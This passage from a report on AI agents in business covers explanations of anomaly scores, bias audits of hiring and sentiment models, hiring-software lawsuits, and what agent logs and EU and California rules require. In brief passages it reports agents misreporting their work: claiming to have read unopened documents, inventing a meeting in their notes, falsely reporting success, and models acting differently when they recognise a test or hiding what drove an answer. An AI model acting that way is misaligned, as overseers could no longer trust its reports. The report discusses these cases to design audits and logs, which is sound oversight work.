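| Usual | New | 40 |
| High | New | 90 |

The high amount adds 20 points with the usual bank account (30 − 10) and 50 with a new one (90 − 40), for an average of 35. The new account adds 30 or 60 points, for an average of 45. The two averages add up to 80, the whole difference between 10 and 90.

The accountant now knows to check the bank account first, but still doesn't know whether the supplier really changed banks. The numbers also depend on what counts as usual, so comparing the invoice with the supplier's own history could give a different split from comparing it with all invoices. Much of this score comes from the combination of the two fields, but the method divides that part equally between them, so the accountant does not see that the combination was the warning sign.

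A language model can turn an anomaly score into a sentence, which is easier to read but adds another source of error. If the model is given only the invoice and its score, its explanation of how the detector reached that score is a guess. It might cite the high amount when the bank account caused the flag. The accountant would then confirm the amount with the buyer, clear the flag, and send the money to a fraudster's account.

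Tumpati and colleagues' results give some idea of how well models identify a problem they have noticed themselves. In 1,380 attempts at contradictory documents, the six models noticed a contradiction 1,110 times and named the right kind 994 times. About one warning in ten gave the wrong reason, such as a tax error when the bank balances disagreed. That is fairly good, but the documents were clean and the models chose from a fixed list of 23 codes. In the marketplace study, where the agent explained its findings in its own words, 7% of the reasoning model's answers contradicted its own query results. Neither study tested explanations of a separate detector's score, which the model cannot observe.

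A company can test those explanations by changing the field each one cites and scoring the invoice again. In the example, restoring the usual amount lowers the score from 90 to 40, and restoring the usual bank account lowers it to 30, so both fields mattered. If an explanation cited the invoice date, but changing it to a normal date left the score at 90, the explanation would probably be wrong. The test can mislead when either of two fields is enough to trigger the flag, because changing only one has no effect.

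An accurate explanation may not help its reader. None of the ledger tests measured this, since they graded the agents' output without having accountants use it. The nearest evidence is a Stanford and MIT study of bookkeeping software with AI features. Public Accountant reports that accountants who used the software closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner on average, with no loss of quality. But the study assessed whole products, which also sort transactions and enter data, so explanations may have contributed little.

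A company could measure the effect of explanations alone by giving two groups of accountants the same flagged entries, some with real errors and some harmless, and showing the explanations to only one group. It would need to count the real errors each group dismissed as well as the time taken, because a convincing but wrong explanation would make reviewers faster and less accurate.

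## Bias tests of hiring agents and sentiment scores

A hiring score usually can't be checked against a correct answer, because a company that rejects an applicant never finds out how well that person would have done the job. AlphaEval, for instance, could only compare agents' choices with those of recruiters, who may be biased themselves. A matched-pair test doesn't need a correct answer, because it compares two scores with each other.

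### One CV under two names

Suppose a company wants to test an agent that screens applicants for a job as an accounts assistant. A tester makes two copies of one CV that differ only in the name, Emily Walsh on one and Lakisha Washington on the other. The tester submits each copy in a separate request, with the same job advert and instructions, and records whether the agent would invite the applicant to an interview.

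If the agent invites Emily and rejects Lakisha, the name probably caused the difference. Submitting each copy of the CV several times helps to rule out random variation. A single pair is weak evidence of racial bias, because the agent may have reacted to something else the names suggest, such as social class. The tester repeats the procedure with many CVs, jobs and names, and counts the pairs in which the decisions differ.

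In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles, with a distinctively White name on one profile and a distinctively Black name on the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, made the same decision on both profiles in 94% of pairs. It accepted only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. The gap in acceptance rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

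Pairs with identical decisions don't affect the gap, so the usual check for chance, McNemar's test, uses only the other 1,396 pairs. Its statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186. If the names had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

Changed decisions can affect many applicants even when the overall gap is small. Llama 3.1 8B treated the two applicants differently in 3,643 pairs (15%), but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of only 3.01 points in favour of Black names.

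### The four-fifths rule

US employers and auditors usually look at actual outcomes instead of test pairs. If 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants pass a screening, the ratio of the selection rates is 21/30, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 is presumptive evidence of a problem. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the rule to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978.

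A low ratio is a warning, not proof. If only 100 men and 100 women applied, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The mix of jobs can also produce it, as in this example with two vacancies:

| | Men invited | Women invited |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 200 (40%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Office job | 10 of 100 (10%) | 19 of 190 (10%) |
| Both jobs | 90 of 300 (30%) | 63 of 300 (21%) |

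The agent treated men and women alike for each job, but the overall ratio was 0.70 because more women applied for the job that was harder to get. Even when the disparity is real, an employer can defend the procedure by showing it is job-related and necessary for the business.

A ratio above 0.80 does not show that the agent is unbiased either. If it invited 30% of a million men and 29% of a million women to interview, the ratio would be 0.97, but the gap would be about 15 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance. Another 10,000 women would have been invited at the men's rate.

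The rule's official status is changing. On 16 October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, asked the White House to review a final rule that would rescind the interpretive parts of the EEOC's guidelines. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, these parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact, and the agency planned for the change to take effect in January 2027. Applicants could still sue, because liability comes from the Civil Rights Act itself.

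### Audits that disagree about direction

In Gao and colleagues' audit, only GPT-3.5 Turbo significantly favoured White or male names. The table shows the gaps for five of the models in percentage points. A positive gap means the model favoured White or male names.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
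| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap by sex, favouring women by 5.80 points. For comparison, a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies found that human-run hiring favoured White names by 1.6 points.

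Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but a single model from 2023 is not enough to show that older models in general favoured White men. Gaps in percentage points also don't show whether a model would fail the four-fifths rule. A three-point gap gives a ratio of acceptance rates of about 0.94 if the model accepts half the applicants, and about 0.74 if it accepts a tenth.

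Three months later, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear demographic effect. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In the hiring test, each of 12 CVs appeared under 40 names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points.

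The researchers planted artificial differences in the triage rankings to check that their method could detect bias. They reliably detected the larger differences but not the smallest, so a small bias could still exist. They also averaged results across the five models, which can hide a bias in one of them. Both audits included Qwen3.5 397B, which had favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao and colleagues' test.

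The order in which candidates were listed affected Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings at least as much as race seemed to. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. An agent that reads applications in order of arrival could therefore favour early applicants, and a test that changes only names would miss this bias.

A third audit, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), found large effects against women and non-White candidates. It tested six open models with differently worded job adverts. Adverts that stressed assertive qualities lowered the scores of female candidates, and stressing cooperation partly reversed this. Wording that hinted at excluding some groups lowered the scores of non-White candidates, with an effect size of 0.65 to 0.76, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that the two sets of scores do not overlap.

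This audit differs from the others mainly in that it stated the candidate's race and sex outright. When the researchers removed these labels, they found that the labels were the main cause of the result. CVs seldom contain such labels, but an agent with access to an applicant database might see them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a much larger test, with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals for the same group changed models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. An audit that uses names can therefore find the opposite of one that uses labels or dialect, and both can be correct.

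Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the applications differed in quality, this fell to 2%. A company should therefore include some realistic variation in its test CVs, but keep it balanced between groups. In one of the researchers' side tests, the two groups had different applications, and Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower. Correcting for the different applications reduced the gap to 0.01.

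Age and disability bias are harder to test for, because a name rarely reveals either. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT rated older men's CVs more highly than other applicants'. Kate Glazko and colleagues (2024) added a disability-related award, scholarship and other achievements to a CV. GPT-4 should have ranked this CV first every time because of the extra achievements, but it did so in only about a quarter of 60 trials.

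### A preference for the model's own writing

Applicants increasingly use language models to write their CVs. This creates a bias towards a model's own writing, which audits by race and sex do not measure. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models became common. Each model tested wrote a new summary from the rest of the CV, then chose between its own summary and the original, seeing only those two texts.

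After adjustment for length, tone and other features of the writing, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This is the percentage of the time a model chose its own summary minus the percentage of the time it chose the human one, so GPT-4o's 82% means it chose its own 91% of the time and the human one 9%. In the comparisons that human judges also rated, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own version even when the judges preferred the original. Preferences were weaker and less consistent when models compared their own summaries with another model's. For example, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek V3's summaries to its own.

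In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model to write their summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The selection rate for those who wrote their own was therefore about 0.81 to 0.63 times the rate for those who used the model. The larger disparity would fail the four-fifths rule if use of a writing tool were a protected characteristic. The effect may be smaller when a model reads the whole CV, and the models tested are now old.

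Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced its self-preference from 82% to 61%. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced it to 30%. Replacing the small models with two coin flips would have reduced it to 41%, because random votes dilute any preference, including a preference for better applicants. A company using a majority vote should therefore check that the panel still selects better applicants.

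### How a message becomes a sentiment score

Sentiment analysis rates how positive or negative a text is. Older programs add up values for single words, such as +3 for "great" and −2 for "late". A language model reads the whole message and returns a label or a number, for example from 0 (hostile) to 1 (delighted).

For a sales call, software first transcribes the speech and separates the speakers, so a transcription error can change the score. The model then scores each passage, and a program averages the results. For an employee survey, the program averages the comment scores by team or topic. For a performance review, the model scores the manager's written comments, so the result depends on the manager's writing style as well as the employee's work.

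A sentiment model can give different scores to messages that mean the same thing. In African American English, "the new driver be on time" means that the driver is usually punctual, but a model that doesn't recognize this use of "be" may not score the sentence as praise. A customer writing in a second language might write "you must send me new invoice today" where a native speaker would write "could you send me a new invoice today?", and a model may score the first as angry.

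The best-known early test of such differences is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad published in 2018. It has 8,640 short English sentences, many in pairs that differ only in a name or a word such as "he" or "she". The researchers ran them through 219 systems for measuring emotion. Most systems scored sentences with African American names slightly higher for anger, fear and sadness, and sentences with European American names slightly higher for joy. The differences were typically a few hundredths on a scale from 0 to 1.

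More recent tests have mostly looked for bias in related tasks instead of sentiment scores. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) examined which adjectives ten models associate with speakers of different dialects. Nine of the models linked African American English with more negative adjectives when the speaker was a neighbour, and all ten did so when the speaker was a roommate.

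*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found similar effects for German dialects. Models' decisions about speakers were significantly biased in 117 of 120 combinations. The models tended to see dialect speakers as friendlier, so not every bias was negative. A sentiment score could therefore rise or fall depending on whether the instructions emphasise friendliness or competence.

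Models also understand some dialects less well. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard English and rewrote them in other varieties. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 7 to 20 percentage points for Singaporean and African American English. The models were small or are now old, and none of the rewritten questions imitated learners' English, so the effect on second-language writers is less certain.

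A person's nationality can also shift a model's decisions. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) found less nationality bias in English than in other languages. In those other languages, asking the model to reason step by step often made the bias worse. A company that tests its sentiment scores only in English could therefore miss bias in the scores of customers who write in Spanish or Arabic.

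These results make it likely that a sentiment score is skewed, but they do not show by how much in a current product. A company can measure the skew with matched pairs of messages, although these take more work to make than CVs that differ only in the name. Translating a message into a dialect changes many words, so people who speak both varieties need to confirm that the two versions mean the same and sound equally positive.

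### From a skewed score to a lost sale or a poor appraisal

Suppose a sales agent ranks potential customers by adding up to 80 points for how well the product suits them and up to 20 for the sentiment of their messages. Two customers each get 60 points for suitability and write equally enthusiastic messages, but one writes in a dialect. The agent's sentiment model scores the dialect message 0.7 and the other 0.8, so the customers' totals are 74 and 76. If the sales team calls only customers with at least 75 points, it won't call the customer who wrote in dialect.

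That customer will probably not buy, so the low score will look right in the sales records. If the company later uses those records to adjust its ranking, it may give sentiment more weight. The company could test whether the score predicts sales by calling a few randomly chosen customers below the threshold.

A small skew in sentiment scores can matter in appraisals because it repeats across messages. Suppose the model scores each message from an employee's customers 0.03 too low because many of those customers write in a dialect, while scores for single messages typically vary by 0.2. Nobody would notice the skew in one message. Averaging 1,000 messages reduces the random variation to about 0.006 (0.2/√1,000) but leaves the skew at 0.03. The employee then has a consistently lower average than equally good colleagues, and the large number of messages makes that average look reliable.

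If a manager writes blunt second-language English, the model may score everyone the manager reviews too low. Comparing employees within that team would not reveal the bias, because they all have the same disadvantage.

### What New York City's audits found

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit each year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Auditors report selection rates and ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. For tools that give scores, they compare the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not set a ratio below which an employer must stop using the tool.

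These ratios can reveal a disparity, but *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that they do not identify the decisions or factors behind it. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 could not tell from the ratio whether the agent penalised women or whether more women had applied for the harder job.

Few audits became public in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so a missing report does not prove a violation.

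*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that city officials also found few violations, although fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. Self-reporting and complaints have therefore worked poorly under the law, and they have not shown how often hiring tools are biased.

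### Three lawsuits over hiring software

The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, programmed its hiring software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that in 2020 it turned away more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. The software applied a simple rule and did not use a language model to do this. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000. The case began after a rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview, which was in effect a matched-pair test.

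Mobley v. Workday is much broader and was still undecided in early December 2026. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company in February 2023 after employers that used its platform rejected him more than 100 times. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let most of the case proceed, partly because Workday might count as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or older to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 did.

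In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for permission to represent much larger groups of applicants, defined by race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, their experts found disparities of more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. These disparities are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still be small, since a gap of one percentage point among two million applicants would also produce about 15 standard deviations. The figures also do not show whether the software caused the disparities.

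Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the available data did not include it. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

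The plaintiffs also allege that the software uses stand-ins for disability, such as gaps in employment. In June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss this claim, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Workday says its technology considers only job qualifications, but a gap in a CV can lower a disabled applicant's score without any mention of disability. A tester would have to change the gap itself to detect this, because two copies of a CV that differ only in the name would contain the same gap.

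The suit against Eightfold, another hiring software company, alleges secrecy rather than bias. Two applicants sued in a California court on 20 January 2026, claiming that Eightfold scored applicants from 0 to 5 without their knowledge. They argue that such scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, so applicants should be able to see and correct them. In *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, Jacobs reports that a company spokesperson denied that Eightfold gathers data from social media and said the system uses information from candidates and employers. Eightfold's motion to dismiss has been before the court since 9 July, and Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* reported no ruling. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could see their own scores, which would help them find errors but would not show whether other groups scored higher.

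### What one applicant can notice

Applicants can notice when a rejection arrives at an odd time or gives a false reason. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that Mobley became suspicious after a rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, said some replies wrongly told her that she lacked a minimum requirement. These signs suggest automation or a mistake, but not discrimination, because an unbiased program can also reject people at night.

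A long series of rejections is weak evidence of bias too. If employers reject 98% of applicants for a type of job, someone who applies for 100 such jobs has about a 13% chance of being rejected every time (0.98¹⁰⁰). To detect bias, the applicant would need to know how similar people from other groups fared, and it may be that only the employer or the software company has that information. Many applicants also do not know that an employer uses AI. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest this is one reason there have been few lawsuits.

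Government agencies can demand records that applicants cannot get. But the EEOC has told its staff to close most cases that allege only unequal outcomes, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. Applicants can still bring such claims themselves. The directive does not cover an explicit age limit like iTutorGroup's, because that is intentional discrimination.

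Applying twice under different details exposed iTutorGroup's rule because it had no exceptions. The same test would rarely expose a bias like GPT-3.5 Turbo's. An applicant who submitted one pair of CVs to that model, one with a White name and one with a Black name, would have had a 94% chance of getting the same answer for both, a 4% chance that only the CV with the White name succeeded, and a 2% chance that only the CV with the Black name did.

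## What an agent's log must record

An employer can test whether an applicant's name affected a rejection by running the application again under a different name. A fair comparison requires the CV, job advert, instructions and model version from the original run, so the employer must have stored them at the time. Anyone investigating a wrong order or payment months later also needs a stored record of the agent's inputs, instructions and model version.

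### The parts of a trace

A trace is the ordered record of one agent run, from the request to the final message. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for monitoring software, has conventions for recording what language models and agents do. In its format, a trace is a tree of timed operations called spans. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes the usual arrangement, with one span for the whole run at the top and a span for each model call and tool call beneath it. The trace of a laptop order might look like this:

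- Run of the purchasing agent, 10:02 to 10:09
  - Model call: choose the next step
  - Tool call: search the supplier list (result: three suppliers)
  - Model call: compare the offers
  - Tool call: ask for approval (result: approved)
  - Tool call: create the purchase order (result: order 8841)
  - Model call: write the final message

The span for a tool call normally has the tool's name, an identifier for the call and, if the call failed, the type of error. It can also hold the arguments (the values the agent sent) and the result. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes both optional, and recommends that monitoring software leave out prompts and model outputs unless the user asks for them. Such content is often sensitive and can be expensive to store.

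With these default settings, the log would record that the agent called the ordering tool at 10:08 and got no error, but not the supplier, quantity or price, so a reader could not tell whether the order was right. Nor could a reader find out why Kimi K3 failed to switch off the automatic email reply in OfficePrism, because the mistake was in the tool call's arguments, which the log would omit.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in a version from before June 2026, has fields for the agent's name and version, the model, the conversation and the data source. It has no field for the person who approved an action, the company rule that applied or the state of the database, so a company has to add these itself, even with all the optional content switched on.

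The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still marks them as in development, and had issued no official release by 21 August. The conventions now also cover planning steps and a standard way to store the score that an evaluator gives a run. Products that follow different versions can name the same field differently, so a company that changes its monitoring software may miss older runs when it searches its logs.

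### A sample record for twenty laptops

Suppose the team leader in the earlier purchasing example finds another $1,000 and decides to buy from supplier B. A complete record of the order could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Number 5172, 4 May 2026, 10:02 to 10:09 |
| Requester | Dana Reyes, team leader, who can request purchases but not approve them |
| Request | Twenty laptops within 14 days for at most $19,000 |
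| Agent | Purchasing agent 2.3, exact model version, version 14 of the instructions |
| Documents read | Offers from suppliers A, B and C; supplier list, version 311 |
| Proposed action | Order 20 laptops at $950 each from supplier B (number 4410), total $19,000 |
| Rule applied | Purchasing rule 7, version 3: orders above $10,000 need approval. Order held |
| Approver | Sam Lindqvist, finance manager, 10:07, for this supplier, quantity and total |
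| Database before | Supplier 4410 approved; $19,000 in the budget; no open order for this request |
| Tool result | Order 8841 created, no error |
| Database after | One open order, 8841, for 20 laptops from supplier 4410; $0 in the budget |
| Final message | Supplier B will deliver 20 laptops by 11 May |

Most of the checks on this record compare two rows. If the proposed action differs from what the manager approved, the agent changed the order after the approval. Two open orders in the "after" row would mean a duplicate, and no open order would mean the agent falsely reported success in its final message.

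The "after" row must come from a fresh database query. The harness or the purchasing system should write the whole record, and the agent should not be able to edit it. Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, wrote in its own notes about a security meeting that never took place.

Koch and Wellbrock propose a minimum record for any action that changes something outside the agent. It has seven parts:

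- the identity and authority behind the action
- the rule that applied and its verdict
- the state beforehand
- the exact action proposed
- any approval or exception
- a reference number from the outside system
- a link to the trace

The sample adds the model and instruction versions, the documents read, the state afterwards and the final message.

To record the state before the agent acts, Koch and Wellbrock suggest storing a reference instead of a copy, such as the version of the supplier list or a hash of the budget. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file changes. The company can use it to check that a given copy of the budget is the one the agent used, but can't reconstruct the budget from it, so it also has to keep the old copies.

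### Failures that a missing field hides

Koch and Wellbrock illustrate their list with a procurement agent that fails in different ways. These are worked scenarios, not incidents at real companies.

An agent may send an order to an unapproved firm because its supplier record is outdated. If the log records only that the supplier was approved, the order looks correct. If it also records the version of the supplier list, an auditor can see that the agent used, say, version 298 when version 311 was current, and can search for every other order that relied on version 298. Koch and Wellbrock propose checking the approved list when the order goes out, which would prevent the bad order instead of revealing it later.

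The log must also record who gave each approval and the state of the records at the time. Suppose a manager approved an order for $17,000 from supplier A, and the agent then switched to supplier B for $19,000 because A was too slow. If the log contained only an approval and an order, it would not show that the manager had approved a different order. The purchase may have been sensible, but the company could not establish who had approved what, and asking the manager months later is a poor substitute for a record.

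The log should also list the files the agent opened and the requests that were refused. Some of the legal agents that Geng and Liu tested claimed to have covered documents they had never opened, which such a list would expose. If a crude rule blocks a legitimate emergency purchase, a log of only completed orders will not show it.

Knowing which model version an agent ran on helps a company find the cause of an error. In *AgentArcEval*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined the design of Luna, an Australian assistant for tax professionals that ran on GPT-4o. They point out that knowing the exact version helps to separate a weakness of the model from a problem with the prompt, the retrieved documents or the configuration. If an agent starts booking software subscriptions to the wrong account, the first thing to check is whether its model or instructions changed shortly before.

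### Records for finance and HR agents

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework published in July for assessing company agents, works through examples from finance and human resources. These examples are also illustrative.

The finance agent receives a request to pay a known supplier $75,000 using saved bank details. The requester may create payment requests, but payments above $50,000 need a finance approver, and nobody has approved this one. The agent's memory shows that the company has paid the supplier before, which has no bearing on whether it may pay now. The agent should prepare the payment, hold it and ask for approval. The log should contain:

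- the requester's identity and role
- the version of the payment policy and the condition that failed
- the tool and a hash of the payment details
- the decision to hold the payment, with the time
- proof that the prepared payment did not go out
- an identifier for running the decision again

When the approval arrives, the system makes the decision again, releases the payment and links the new record to the old one. Without the link, an auditor might see one refused payment and one completed payment of the same amount and suspect that someone evaded the limit.

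A company should store what the agent produced, because it may not be able to reproduce it later. Unlike a spending rule, a language model may give a different answer when rerun, as the repeated runs in Kolli and colleagues' marketplace study showed. The developer may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the investigation.

In Sure's example, an HR agent answers a manager's question about an employee's leave. Its search returns an outdated policy page, its memory contains an exception once granted to someone else, and the employee's location has a stricter rule. The agent should follow the current policy and the local rule, and refer any request for an exception to a person. The log should record how recent each source was, which location rule applied, why the agent disregarded the remembered exception and why it referred the case to a person. These details matter more here than in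 purchasing because answering a question changes no database, so if the manager wrongly refuses the leave, the log may be the only evidence of which policy the agent used.

CAGE-1 has no example of an agent that screens applicants. Judging by the bias tests, such an agent's log would need to include the CV as the model received it, the job advert, the instructions, the score, the cut-off and the final decision. With these, an employer can change one detail and run the application again. To compare selection rates, the employer also needs applicants' sex, age, ethnicity and disability status, which the screening agent should not see. Workday is already citing missing age data in the lawsuit against it.

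Keeping such data also creates legal risks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, lets companies process especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but only if they cannot do so with other data. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends, whichever comes first. An employer should therefore store this data separately from the ordinary log, which the employer may have to keep longer.

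### What a complete log leaves open

A log shows what an agent did, but not whether that was right. The sample record shows an order for supplier B, and every entry could be accurate even if the team leader had meant a different kind of laptop. To find that error, someone has to compare the record with something outside it, such as the requester's reply or the delivered goods. Similarly, a perfect trace of the APEX-Accounting run that overlooked the lawyers' fees would show two balances that agreed.

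Sure separates evidence from control for a related reason. A log may show exactly how an agent paid $75,000 without approval, but the money is still gone. The same record is more useful if the payment system has to create it before sending the money, because the system can then block the payment if the record names no approver.

Many traces also include reasoning that the model writes before it acts. This text can point an investigator to a likely cause, but it may leave out what drove the action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old, and test questions differ from business tasks, but a hiring agent could still write that an applicant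 lacked experience when the name had lowered the score. Running the application again under another name gives better evidence than the written explanation.

Full logs also collect the company's most sensitive material in one place. An HR agent's logs can contain salaries and medical details, and a legal agent's can contain advice from the company's lawyers. In many countries such advice is privileged, so the other side in a lawsuit normally cannot demand it. Sending the logs to an outside monitoring service could weaken that protection, so the legal department should decide where they go.

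Removing personal details from a log reduces the risk but can also remove evidence of a mistake. Lu and colleagues list requirements for Luna that include logging every query, response and piece of user feedback, and stripping personal and sensitive company data from inputs and outputs. That may work for general tax questions. But if an HR agent changes the record of the wrong Maria Garcia, a log that replaces both names with "employee" will not show the mistake. Replacing each person's name with a different code, and storing the key elsewhere, would let reviewers tell the two apart.

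OpenTelemetry recommends a similar separation for systems in production when the content is sensitive or large. The trace contains only references, and the prompts and documents go into a separate store with its own access rules. An engineer can then see that a tool call failed without reading a candidate's CV. The two stores need matching retention periods, because a reference is useless once the document it points to has been deleted.

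### How much to keep, and at what cost

Public figures on how many companies keep usable traces are hard to find. The closest may be the 16% of organisations in Sinch's survey that could not work out why a withdrawn agent had failed. Some of them probably lacked adequate logs, but others may have had complete logs that did not show the cause. The survey also gives no information about logging at companies that have never had to investigate a failure.

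Published storage costs for agent traces are equally scarce, and OpenTelemetry warns of high costs without giving amounts. An agent usually sends the model the entire conversation so far at each step, so a log that stores every full input saves the same text repeatedly, which drives up the cost. As a rough example, if each of 20 steps adds 5 kilobytes of text, such a log takes up 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050 kilobytes, compared with 100 kilobytes if each piece of text is stored once.

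A company with a million such runs a year would accumulate about 1,050 gigabytes of logs in the wasteful version. At an assumed $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing a full year of logs would cost about $21 a month. Services that make traces searchable charge much more, and long documents or images can multiply the volume. But for text, storage cost alone is a weak reason to discard the record of a $19,000 order. Controlling access, answering legal requests and deleting data on time probably cost more than storage.

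Many monitoring systems save money by keeping only a sample of traces. A 10% sample gives nearly the same average response time as the full set, but it would leave nine out of ten wrong orders with no trace to investigate. A company could instead sample traces from runs that only read data and keep the trace of every run that changes a record, sends a payment or makes a decision about a person.

### Legal duties to log and retain

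The EU's AI Act has the broadest logging rules, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for screening job applicants, deciding on promotions or dismissals, and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Agents that order laptops, reconcile ledgers or review supplier contracts are generally not classed as high-risk.

The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and let both the provider and the company using the system monitor it. The article states what the logs are for, but lists required fields only for some biometric systems. It does not prescribe the rows in the sample record, though an employer would struggle to monitor a hiring agent without most of them.

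Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose. According to the text published by activeMind.legal, the minimum is six months unless another law sets a different period, and financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. Article 26 sets the same minimum for companies that use the systems. If the logs are on the software seller's servers, an employer should make sure its contract gives it access to them.

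Six months can be too short a time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. Jake Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot took place 15 months before the tribunal's ruling. The chatbot would not have been high-risk under the Act, but if its log had been deleted after six months, Moffatt's screenshot might have been the only record of the chatbot's answer.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.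 An employer could therefore use an older hiring agent after December 2027 without the Act requiring it to keep the agent's logs. Replacing the agent's language model might count as a significant change and end that exemption.

California's rules already apply and set a longer minimum. Since 1 October 2025, the state's Civil Rights Council has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, along with other employment records. This covers the inputs and outputs of a decision, and data used to customise the system for the employer. A Californian employer that rejected an applicant in January 2026 must keep the records until at least January 2030, whereas the EU's six-month minimum, had it been in force, would have ended in July 2026.

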